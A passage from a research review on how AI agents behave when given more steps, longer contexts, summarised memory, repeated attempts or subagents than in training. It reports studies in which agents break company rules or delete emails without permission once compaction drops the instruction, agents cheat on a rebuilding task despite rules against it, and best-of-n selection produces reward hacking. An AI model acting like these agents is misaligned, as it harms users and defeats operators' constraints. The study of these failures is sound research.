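| 50 throughout | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| Raised in stages from 15 to 50 | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| Raised steadily from 10 to 50 | 67.5% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 77.9% | 73.6% |

Elastic Horizon did best on both benchmarks. On AppWorld, it used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step and beat a fixed limit of 50 by 12 points. If limits between 30 and 60 are equally good, settling within that range can't explain the whole lead. Changing the limit during training may have helped, as in Shen and colleagues' curriculum, or part of the lead may be due to chance.

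Each point on the curve is a different agent, trained under its own step limit. The experiment therefore shows how much a higher training limit improves the resulting agent, and the plateau can't be used to predict what happens when an operator gives a finished agent more steps. According to Zhang and colleagues, both benchmarks also end every run at 50 steps, which may account for some of the flatness above that point.

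Training on longer runs can make an agent worse at tasks it could already do. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that learned to use a computer's command line from runs of different lengths. On a task involving the text editor Vim, the agent trained at the paper's 8K setting succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and averaged 13 rounds of action, while the one trained at 16K succeeded in 3 of 8 and averaged 23. Eight attempts are too few to measure the size of the effect. In failed runs on a web-scraping task, the 16K agent often had a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem and broke the script while trying to fix it. The same agent was the best at recovering on tasks where recovery was necessary, so it had learned to keep going but not when to stop.

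### Runs of hundreds of steps

Some tasks have no natural end, so every extra step lengthens the task itself. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each job is simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. In failed runs, agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or drifted into loops of irrelevant activity, from which they rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear relation to when the context window filled up, so a full context was probably not the main cause.

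These results are for models from early 2025, so they don't show how well current agents perform. Andon Labs has since released Vending-Bench 2, which, according to *AutoVend* (2026), extends the business to a simulated year and has an Arena version in which several agents compete. *AutoVend* also points out that it is hard to tell from final results why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent that earns steadily for ten months and then loses the money may end with the same balance as one that never sold much, though only the first broke down late in the run. The harness can also cause failures, for example by dropping an order from the agent's context. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats separating the model's contribution from the harness's as an unsolved problem.

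*UltraHorizon* (2025) tests exploration instead of routine work by having agents experiment in three simulated environments to discover hidden rules. Runs average more than 35,000 tokens and 60 tool calls under the standard settings, and more than 200,000 tokens and 400 calls under the heaviest. Human participants scored much higher than the agents, and simple scaling did not close the gap.

*UltraHorizon* sorts the failures into eight types and traces them to a lack of basic abilities the task requires and to "in-context locking", in which an agent gets stuck in a pattern already established in its context. For instance, an agent that settles on a wrong rule early may spend its remaining calls on experiments that assume the rule is correct. More steps help such an agent little unless something makes it reconsider the rule.

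Neither benchmark establishes how many steps the models had trained on, so the failures can't be attributed to exceeding a training limit. Context length doesn't seem to be enough to explain them either, since Sinha and colleagues' experiment suggests that mistakes in the context can matter more than how full it is.

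## Longer contexts and summarised memory

Each step an agent takes adds text to its context, so an operator who raises the step limit must eventually give the model a longer context or have the harness discard some of the text. A longer context can exceed the lengths the model trained on, and discarding text can remove something the agent still needs.

### Why a model can fail at twice its training length

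Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which each token draws information from earlier tokens through attention. The model computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every earlier one. An earlier token gets more weight the better its key matches the query. This matching doesn't depend on word order, so the model also needs a way to encode positions.

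Most models use rotary position encoding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane and rotates it by an angle that depends on the token's position m:

angle = m × θⱼ, where θⱼ = 10,000^(−2j/d)

Here d is the length of the vector and j numbers the pairs, starting from 0. When the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, their positions affect the score only through the difference between their rotations, (m − n)θⱼ. The score therefore depends on how far apart the tokens are, not on their absolute positions.

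Length can still cause problems because a longer text contains longer distances between tokens. In the original LLaMA 7B model, d is 128. The fastest pair makes a full turn about every 6 tokens, and the slowest needs about 54,000. Over a training sequence of 4,096 tokens, the fastest pair passes through every angle hundreds of times, while the slowest turns only 27 degrees. At 8,192 tokens, the slowest pair turns up to 54 degrees, which includes angles that never occurred in training.

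In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that LLaMA 7B's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 7.2 at its training length of 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,096. They also fitted attention score curves of the RoPE form to random points at distances of up to 2,048 tokens. The curves stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but could exceed 8,000 outside it. Attention divides a fixed total of weight among all the tokens, so one very large score takes weight away from every other token, including those close by. This would explain why a model trained at 2,048 tokens could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was at position 2,900.

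### Rescaling positions, and what developers do now

Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy called position interpolation, which scales the positions in a long text down to the range the model was trained on. Running a model trained at 4,096 tokens on 32,768 means dividing every position by eight. Token 32,000 gets position 4,000, neighbouring tokens are an eighth of a position apart, and the slowest pair again turns no more than 27 degrees. The model was not trained on fractional positions, but they lie between positions it was trained on. With this method and 1,000 steps of further training, the researchers extended LLaMA's window from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, and the 7B model predicted text slightly better with the full window than with 2,048 tokens. Without the rescaling, more than 10,000 steps of further training extended the usable window only to 2,560 tokens.

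Dividing every position by the same number also slows the fast pairs, which the model uses to tell neighbouring tokens apart. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) report in *YaRN* that models extended this way began to degrade beyond about eight times their original length. Their method, also called YaRN, adjusts each pair according to how many turns it makes within the training length. For LLaMA models, it leaves pairs that make more than 32 turns unchanged, slows pairs that make less than one turn by the full factor, and blends the two treatments in between. It also sharpens the attention weights slightly. A Llama 2 model that they trained further on 64,000-token texts kept improving up to 128,000 tokens when they set the factor for that length, but broke down at 128,000 when they set it for 64,000.

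These methods date from 2023. Developers now mostly reach long contexts by training on long sequences. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. From 64,000 on, the model uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to a selection of the earlier text, to reduce computation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate stage that extends the window to a million tokens, using 0.9 trillion of about 12 trillion training tokens. The model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) trained on about 100 billion tokens in sequences of just over a million each.

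YaRN is still used to extend a context window past the longest training sequences. *TuringLLM* (2026), from the carmaker Xpeng, describes a model trained on up to 128,000 tokens and run at 512,000 with no further training. Its score on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, declined modestly, from 84.9 at 128,000 tokens to 81.3 at 256,000 and 77.4 at 512,000. Qwen3-8B's score dropped much more over a fourfold extension with YaRN, from 89.3 at 32,000 tokens to 61.6 at 128,000. The comparison somewhat favours the Xpeng model, because its long-context training included synthetic retrieval and counting tasks similar to RULER's. It also has a different architecture, with full attention in only 4 of its 24 layers.

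A model given a million-token window in this kind of training may not have practised agent runs of that length. Most of the long sequences may be books, code and web pages, and the limits in later reinforcement learning can be far lower. Long training windows can also reduce accuracy on short tasks. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that accuracy stopped rising or began to fall once the training window reached 15 to 32 times the average length of the test examples.

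### The context a model accepts and the context it uses well

A model may accept 400,000 tokens and still work much better with 20,000. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, measured this on agents by keeping the instructions fixed while the surroundings grew. One of their 15 tasks asks the agent to collect final exam dates from a course website and an inbox and enter them in a spreadsheet. A generator adds courses, announcements and emails until the text an agent would need to read reaches a chosen length. Each model made 75 runs at each length:

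| Model | Context window | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Overflow explains part of the fall. At the 128,000 setting, Opus 4.5's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, so the harness had to cut off the oldest text. But GPT-5.2's runs averaged 141,000 tokens and Gemini's 101,000, well within their windows, and their scores were still 33 and 43 points lower than at the shortest setting. In one failed run, an agent looked through the first 100 products of a shop that had more than 200, found none that qualified and stopped. In another, an agent read a vibration value of 1.61 correctly but later wrote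 it down as 2.46.

A bigger shop also takes more page requests to search, so Zeng and colleagues measured the combined effect of length and workload. Scores also fall on simpler question answering. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models lost a median of 10.4 points when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened the input without changing the task. They put the material for a question first, then irrelevant essays, then the question. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still repeat the material and question word for word on 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the problems dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers hid the filler from attention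 but left token positions unchanged. They concluded that length alone reduces accuracy. The effect was far smaller in some stronger models. GPT-4o lost one point on the same kind of question with 30,000 tokens of blank space.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes the conclusion, at least for finding facts. Each test text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. When the rest of the text was neutral filler, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed at 96–100% accuracy up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of similar sentences about codes, accuracy fell to 11–21% at 8,000 tokens and above. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave the river a different code.

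The formula for attention suggests why. If the relevant text has score s and the other tokens have scores sⱼ, the relevant text gets a share of

e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(sⱼ))

With s = 10, a thousand irrelevant tokens that score 0 reduce this share only to 96%, but one competing token that also scores 10 reduces it to about half.

Liu also tested the hidden-filler method. Hiding neutral filler lowered the score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it. Hiding filler probably creates long gaps between positions, a pattern absent from the model's training, so Du and colleagues' version of this test doesn't isolate length. Their blank-space result is better supported, because blank space also hurt Liu's model on multiple-choice questions. Length may therefore affect reasoning even if it barely affects retrieval. Both studies rely mainly on small models.

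An agent's history contains a lot of outdated text that can interfere with its use of current information, such as old versions of a file and test results from before the latest edit. If this interference is the main problem, removing outdated text should help more than shortening the context indiscriminately.

### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied context compaction in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. Its default method has three steps:

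1. **Trigger.** After each turn, the harness compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold. Most harnesses set this at 90–95% of the window.
2. **Summary.** The harness asks the model to summarise its work so far, including any requests and constraints that should persist.
3. **Continuation.** The harness discards the history and starts a fresh context with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue.

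The next summary builds on the previous one, so a detail that drops out is gone for good unless it also exists somewhere else.

The researchers ran agents on three long benchmarks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding a program from its documentation and behaviour, and training a small language model. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The OpenAI models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold and at most about twice at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, scored about the same at every threshold. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. Newer models may write better summaries or have had more practice in training at continuing from one. With only three papers and two runs per setting, the study could also have missed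 moderate effects.

Salle and colleagues think these benchmarks make compaction look safer than it is, because the goal never changes and the agent can reread its progress in files. As a contrast, they cite an earlier GPT-5 agent that relied on compaction and scored 70.5 on a search benchmark but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input.

### What summaries leave out

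Compaction tends to lose more of the instructions about how an agent should behave than of those about what it should build. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real sessions between users and coding agents, containing 269 instructions given before a compaction. The next summary omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

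The program-rebuilding task came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. The first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.9 rules, and the tenth omitted 1.9. Part of this increase may come from a change in the mix of models, because only some runs reached a tenth summary. The models differed widely, with Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7. The omissions don't explain the cheating, which began before the first summary.

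An agent can also lose the reasons for earlier decisions, including what it tried and why that failed. The nearest measurement comes from runs in which the harness deleted the model's reasoning before the summary. GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether a lost instruction changes what the agent does. They asked an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and told it not to act until they told it to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction and a neutral prompt to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

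Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average, compared with 81% in Salle and colleagues' real sessions. The tests were harsher because Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models to write the summaries and inserted the instructions into long histories, often assembled from unrelated conversations. Retention also fell with length in one set of agent histories, from about 90% at 10,000 tokens to much less at 100,000.

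Summarising the context can also remove safety rules. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something that would break it. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in the context. After the context was summarised once, they did so in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule. When the summary included the rule, they never broke it.

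Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but only 6 for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the company rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Chen used deliberately short summaries, so operators should expect lower rates with longer ones. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%.

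The most reliable fix is to keep rules out of the text that gets summarised. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. Reinserting the exact rule after each compaction also returned the violation rate to zero, using about 47 tokens. Repeating the instruction worked less well in the inbox test, where deletions still occurred in 13 of 100 sessions. In at least one of those sessions, the summary described the task as making deletions rather than suggesting them, and a restated rule then conflicts with that description.

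### A larger window, compaction or external notes

An agent can also keep notes in files outside its context and read them when it needs them. The three ways to extend a run differ in what they do to the model's input:

| Method | Length of the input | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Larger window | Within the trained range only if the developer trained at that length | More input at every step, and more text competing for attention |
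| Compaction | Stays below the threshold | An extra model call, and the loss of whatever the summary omits |
| External notes | Still grows, unless the harness also clears old text | Extra tool calls, and notes that go out of date |

Only compaction keeps the input short by itself, and it keeps the input within the trained lengths if the operator sets the threshold low enough. Wu and colleagues' Reasoning Cache uses the same principle. The content may still be unfamiliar, because a model that never trained on summaries has to continue work that is no longer in its context. Some developers train their models for this. For example, according to Salle and colleagues, Cursor includes self-summarisation in the reinforcement learning of its coding model, Composer.

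Compaction can also reduce total input. If an agent's history grows steadily over 100 calls, compacting it once to a short summary halfway through cuts the total roughly in half.

Zeng and colleagues compared several methods at their 128,000-token setting:

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Compaction | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
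| Notes in files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Handling tool results in code | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

Notes helped the two stronger models, though for GPT-5.2 the gain was four runs out of 75. The compaction row is weak evidence about GPT-5.2 and Gemini, because their threshold was 200,000 tokens and their average run was shorter than that. DeepSeek compacted at 100,000 tokens. Its average run grew from 191,000 tokens to almost 1.5 million, and it had two more successes. The best method overall was to let the model write code that calls the tools and returns only the final result, which keeps bulky output out of the context. This method also shortened the runs.

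An agent still needs good notes even if its full history is saved. When Salle and colleagues wrote the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, no model improved. Another option that takes little compute is to replace old tool results with a short placeholder. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which this method solved as many coding tasks as summarising did, and infers that constraints are lost through rewriting text, not shortening it. The experiment can't support that inference because, as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods left the original task prompt in place.

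An agent's notes can mislead it when they lose information or go out of date. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that when memory systems merged their notes, they kept claims but dropped the limits on how the agent could use them in 48 of 49 combinations of system and model. Storing an authority label with each note eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. In another experiment it describes, agents that only added notes did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while deleting the contradicted notes kept accuracy up.

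## More attempts, more agents and more search

Running an agent several times from the start avoids long contexts, because each attempt begins with an empty context. Each attempt can also stay within the budget the model was trained to work with, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate. The main difficulty is then choosing among the results.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

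pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give 99.4%.

For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the average of this formula over the tasks. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that putting the average success rate into the formula instead gives too high a figure. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how large the error can be. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Different models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding a second model.

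A person or program must still pick out the right answer from the attempts. A simple method is majority voting, which submits the most common answer, but this fails when right answers are rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, drew 10,000 answers per problem and found many problems that the model solved only occasionally. In Iyengar's analysis of the same samples, at least one answer was right on 98% of the MATH problems, but the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%.

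### Checkers that make mistakes

The alternative is a checker, such as a set of software tests or a second language model. Suppose 5% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 475 of the 500 right answers and 190 of the 9,500 wrong ones. About 71% of the accepted answers are therefore right (475 out of 665), and making more attempts doesn't change that share.

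Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that submits one accepted answer at random, or nothing if the checker accepts none. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. After N attempts, the system submits a right answer with probability

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the 71%, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt. In the example, a is 4.75% and s is 6.65%:

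| Attempts | At least one is right | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 93.4% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 35.5% | 14.2% | 50.3% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 69.1% | 27.7% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.4% | 28.5% | 0.1% |

Going from 50 attempts to 100 raises the success rate by about two percentage points and the rate of wrong submissions by almost one. If a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, the operator may do better with ten attempts than with 100.

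The 71% applies to one level of difficulty. If only 0.5% of attempts are right, just 19% of the answers the same checker accepts are right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that when tasks vary in difficulty, the agent solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, on which an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. If the analysis includes a penalty for wrong answers, extra attempts soon make the overall result worse. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern when human experts re-examined accepted mathematics answers. The more attempts a problem had needed, the more often the accepted answer was wrong.

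Real checkers can be much worse than the one in the example. In Iyengar's data, a language-model judge picked at random from a group of eight accepted 93% of right answers to one set of mathematics problems, but also 51% of wrong ones. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls barely changed the results, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA's science questions, where using nine calls instead of one raised success by 4.8 points when the judges had 64 attempts to choose from.

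A checker that works for one model may also fail for its successor. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o, probably because a stronger model's wrong programs are closer to being right. A checker can also do harm when the agent makes only one attempt. With one fix per software bug, filtering the fixes through a language-model checker lowered the share of bugs solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected good fixes and the agent had no others to submit.

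Operators can measure these error rates on a small set of tasks with known answers before deciding how many attempts to allow. Iyengar's planning method does this and came within 0.8 points of the best possible allocation in every setting tested. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

All this assumes the operator has a checker. Benchmark scores often depend on one that exists only in testing. A pass@100 score counts a task as solved if any of the 100 attempts matches the answer key or passes the hidden tests. A customer with a new problem has no answer key, so the score measures what the model can produce rather than what the customer would receive. The same limit applies to the condition in which McFadyen and colleagues told the agent whether each submission was correct. Formal proofs are an exception, because a proof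 checker works as well in deployment as in testing.

### Choosing by a learned score

Many tasks, such as writing a summary, have no pass-or-fail check. A common substitute is a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score answers. In best-of-n selection, the harness generates n answers and submits the one with the highest score.

The harder the selection, the further the submitted answers move from what the model usually writes. The standard measure of this shift is the KL divergence. Rank all the answers the model might give by score, and let u be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere. As Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use in their analysis, the best of n has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near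 1. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the selected answers gives the divergence:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

because E[log u] is −1/n. With n = 16 this is about 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For large n, doubling the number of answers adds only about 0.69 nats.

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for quality, and a large n favours answers whose scores are too high by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting one large reward model play the part of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and selected answers with the small ones. As n grew, the score from the small model kept rising, while the "true" score from the large one rose, peaked and then fell. Their fitted curve for the gain in true score was

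gain = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The decline is slow because KL grows with the logarithm of n. If the peak is at d = 2, it comes at about 150 answers. Three-quarters of the peak gain would remain at 22,000 answers, and all of it would be gone at about 24 million. Over-optimisation is therefore a smaller worry for an operator choosing among 16 answers than this curve might suggest, unless the reward model is poor.

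This can happen even if the model that writes the answers hasn't learned to seek reward, because selection alone can cause it. Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-n, average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. They call this the "inevitability" of reward hacking, which is too strong, because the theorem also allows quality to keep rising forever. It does mean that an operator who finds a peak doesn't have to look for a second one.

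Their remedy is to score a sample of answers with a more trusted judge, find where true quality peaks and stop there. They also tested a softer form of selection, which chooses each answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very large λ it is ordinary best-of-n. In an artificial test where the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, tuning λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n once n reached about 50. Tuning also avoided the decline with trained reward models, but these were tiny, with 44 million parameters. The method also needs the trusted judge for calibration.

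Other remedies make the selector more cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to an existing reward model during selection, without retraining it. It notes that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

### Search in games

Game-playing programs provide older and cleaner evidence about giving agents more resources than they had in training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Like DeepMind's AlphaZero, the program combined a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores what could follow each move. In training, the search examined 64 positions per move.

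The trained programs played better when Jones let them search more than the 64 positions they had searched in training. More search could also make up for less training. A program with a tenth of the training compute needed about 15 times more search to play equally well.

An exact simulator makes this possible. A Hex program can compute exactly which position follows from each move and, at the end of a line, who has won. Looking further ahead can therefore correct the network's mistakes, and trying a bad move in the search only uses up computation. An agent that books travel has to guess how a website or a person will respond, and, as in the constant-error model, the chance that all its guesses are right falls as it plans further ahead. The agent can find out by acting, but it may be unable to undo the action.

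Coding agents fall in between. They can try a change in a copy of the project, run the tests and restore the files, but the tests cover only part of what matters. Tillman expects compute extrapolation to reach further on tasks where an AI can easily recognise small amounts of progress, such as mathematics and cybersecurity. The Hex result is consistent with this.

### Several agents against one

Agents in a team can divide the work or criticise one another's answers. In many studies, gains credited to teamwork come from the extra computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times.

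One of the nine studies shows why. Averaged over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents reached 71.5%. But a majority vote over the five answers the agents gave before debating scored 74.7%, so the debate lowered accuracy and used more tokens. Token use grows quickly with the number of agents, because each agent has to read what all the others write. By the formula in *PACE*, five agents that debate for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 independent answers, if an answer is about as long as the question.

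Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory, which implies that the messages agents send one another can't contain more information about the answer than the full context they come from. The argument assumes that a single agent uses its whole context perfectly, but real models don't, so a team can do better when the context is long or full of distractions.

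Using a team of agents instead of one helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with matched compute. Team performance ranged from 81% higher than a single agent's on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70% lower on a planning task where each step depends on the last. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in results.

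The best recent evidence on coding comes from Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*. They asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build whole programs, either alone or with permission to use up to 20 subagents. Each run ended when the agent declared the work complete. The scores are the share of hidden tests passed, averaged over 30 randomly drawn tasks per benchmark:

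| Model and benchmark | One agent | With subagents | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 → $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 → $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 → $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 → $14.30 |

Subagents raised the score by 1 to 5 points and roughly tripled or quadrupled the cost. The single agent did as well or better at equal cost. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from one task. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

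On 16 hard tasks, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points, partly because the single agent stopped too early. In ProgramBench, the agent has a working copy of the program it must rebuild. Adding one sentence that told a single agent to explore that copy first raised its score by 6.7 points and cost 50% more, while subagents cost 275% more. The median gain from the sentence was only 1.3 points, so it helped a few tasks a great deal and most of them little. The sentence didn't help the two newer models.

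It is uncertain whether subagents matter less with each generation. Lyu and colleagues conclude that they do, as single agents learn to check more of their own work. The average gain from subagents on the 16 tasks fell from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points, but the median gain on the ten hard tasks in the random sample rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4.

Subagents looked better in much longer runs, in which the harness prompted the agent to continue each time it stopped. The team ended clearly ahead at equal cost on a program that displays differences between files, but behind on a compiler. Some of the team's advantage came from starting with an empty context. When Lyu and colleagues cleared a single agent's conversation every three hours but kept its code, it made faster early progress than an agent that kept its history. One agent with a long history spent its first hour on the single open item in its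 notes, and six hours later it had not passed any more tests. These runs continued past the point where the agents would normally stop, but OpenAI's training limits are unknown, so the runs may not have exceeded them.

### Training an agent to direct others

A model can also learn to delegate. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that learned to direct a "swarm" of subagents. Reinforcement learning updated only the main agent, while the subagents were frozen earlier versions of the model. The reward had three parts:

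reward = λ₁ × (subagents launched) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

The first part of the reward keeps the main agent from reverting to doing everything itself. The second keeps it from earning the first by launching subagents with nothing useful to do. Both λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the agent is rewarded only for the result.

The training budget counts critical steps, meaning the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each group. If the main agent takes 5 steps and launches three subagents that take 10, 12 and 40, the run has 45 critical steps, although the agents took 67 in total. Ten more subagents would save no time unless they took over part of the 40-step job. *SwarmBench* (2026) likewise found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained at least as much speed with slightly fewer.

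On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts from the web, the swarm scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single agent 60.6%. But a single agent that periodically discarded old context reached 74.9%, so most of the gain didn't require a swarm. The comparisons don't hold total compute equal. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot has published too little detail for others to reproduce the training.

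Freezing the subagents during training may cause trouble if the operator later uses the newly trained model in both roles, because the main agent then directs subagents that behave differently from those it practised with. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training both roles together. Their method also does not penalise a subagent for a useful report when the team fails, or reward one for a misleading report when the team succeeds. On BrowseComp, this raised accuracy by 2.5 points over joint training with shared credit and cut critical steps by 24.5%.

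There is little evidence on whether a team keeps improving beyond the number of agents it trained with. The closest is *WideSeek-R1* (2026), which varied the number of parallel subagents for a 4-billion-parameter model. Without team training, performance rose at first and then declined at ten subagents, but with training it was still rising at ten. This shows that training can remove a decline, but it shows improvement beyond the trained team size only if the model trained with fewer than ten subagents.

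The launch page on Kimi's website lists a maximum of 100 subagents for K2.5, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists 300 for its successor, K2.6. Neither limit is evidence that the last hundred subagents improve the result. A larger team also makes the main agent's job harder, because that agent has to define more subtasks and read more reports, possibly more than it handled in training. Independent attempts with a majority vote don't have this problem, since no agent reads another's work.

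## New tools, larger spending limits and awareness of the budget

Besides running extra attempts or extra agents with the same tools, an operator can add tools that the model didn't use in training, or let the agent make more calls and spend more money. Agents can use unfamiliar tools badly. They often leave a larger budget unspent, and sometimes they use it up before finishing the job.

### How an agent learns of a tool

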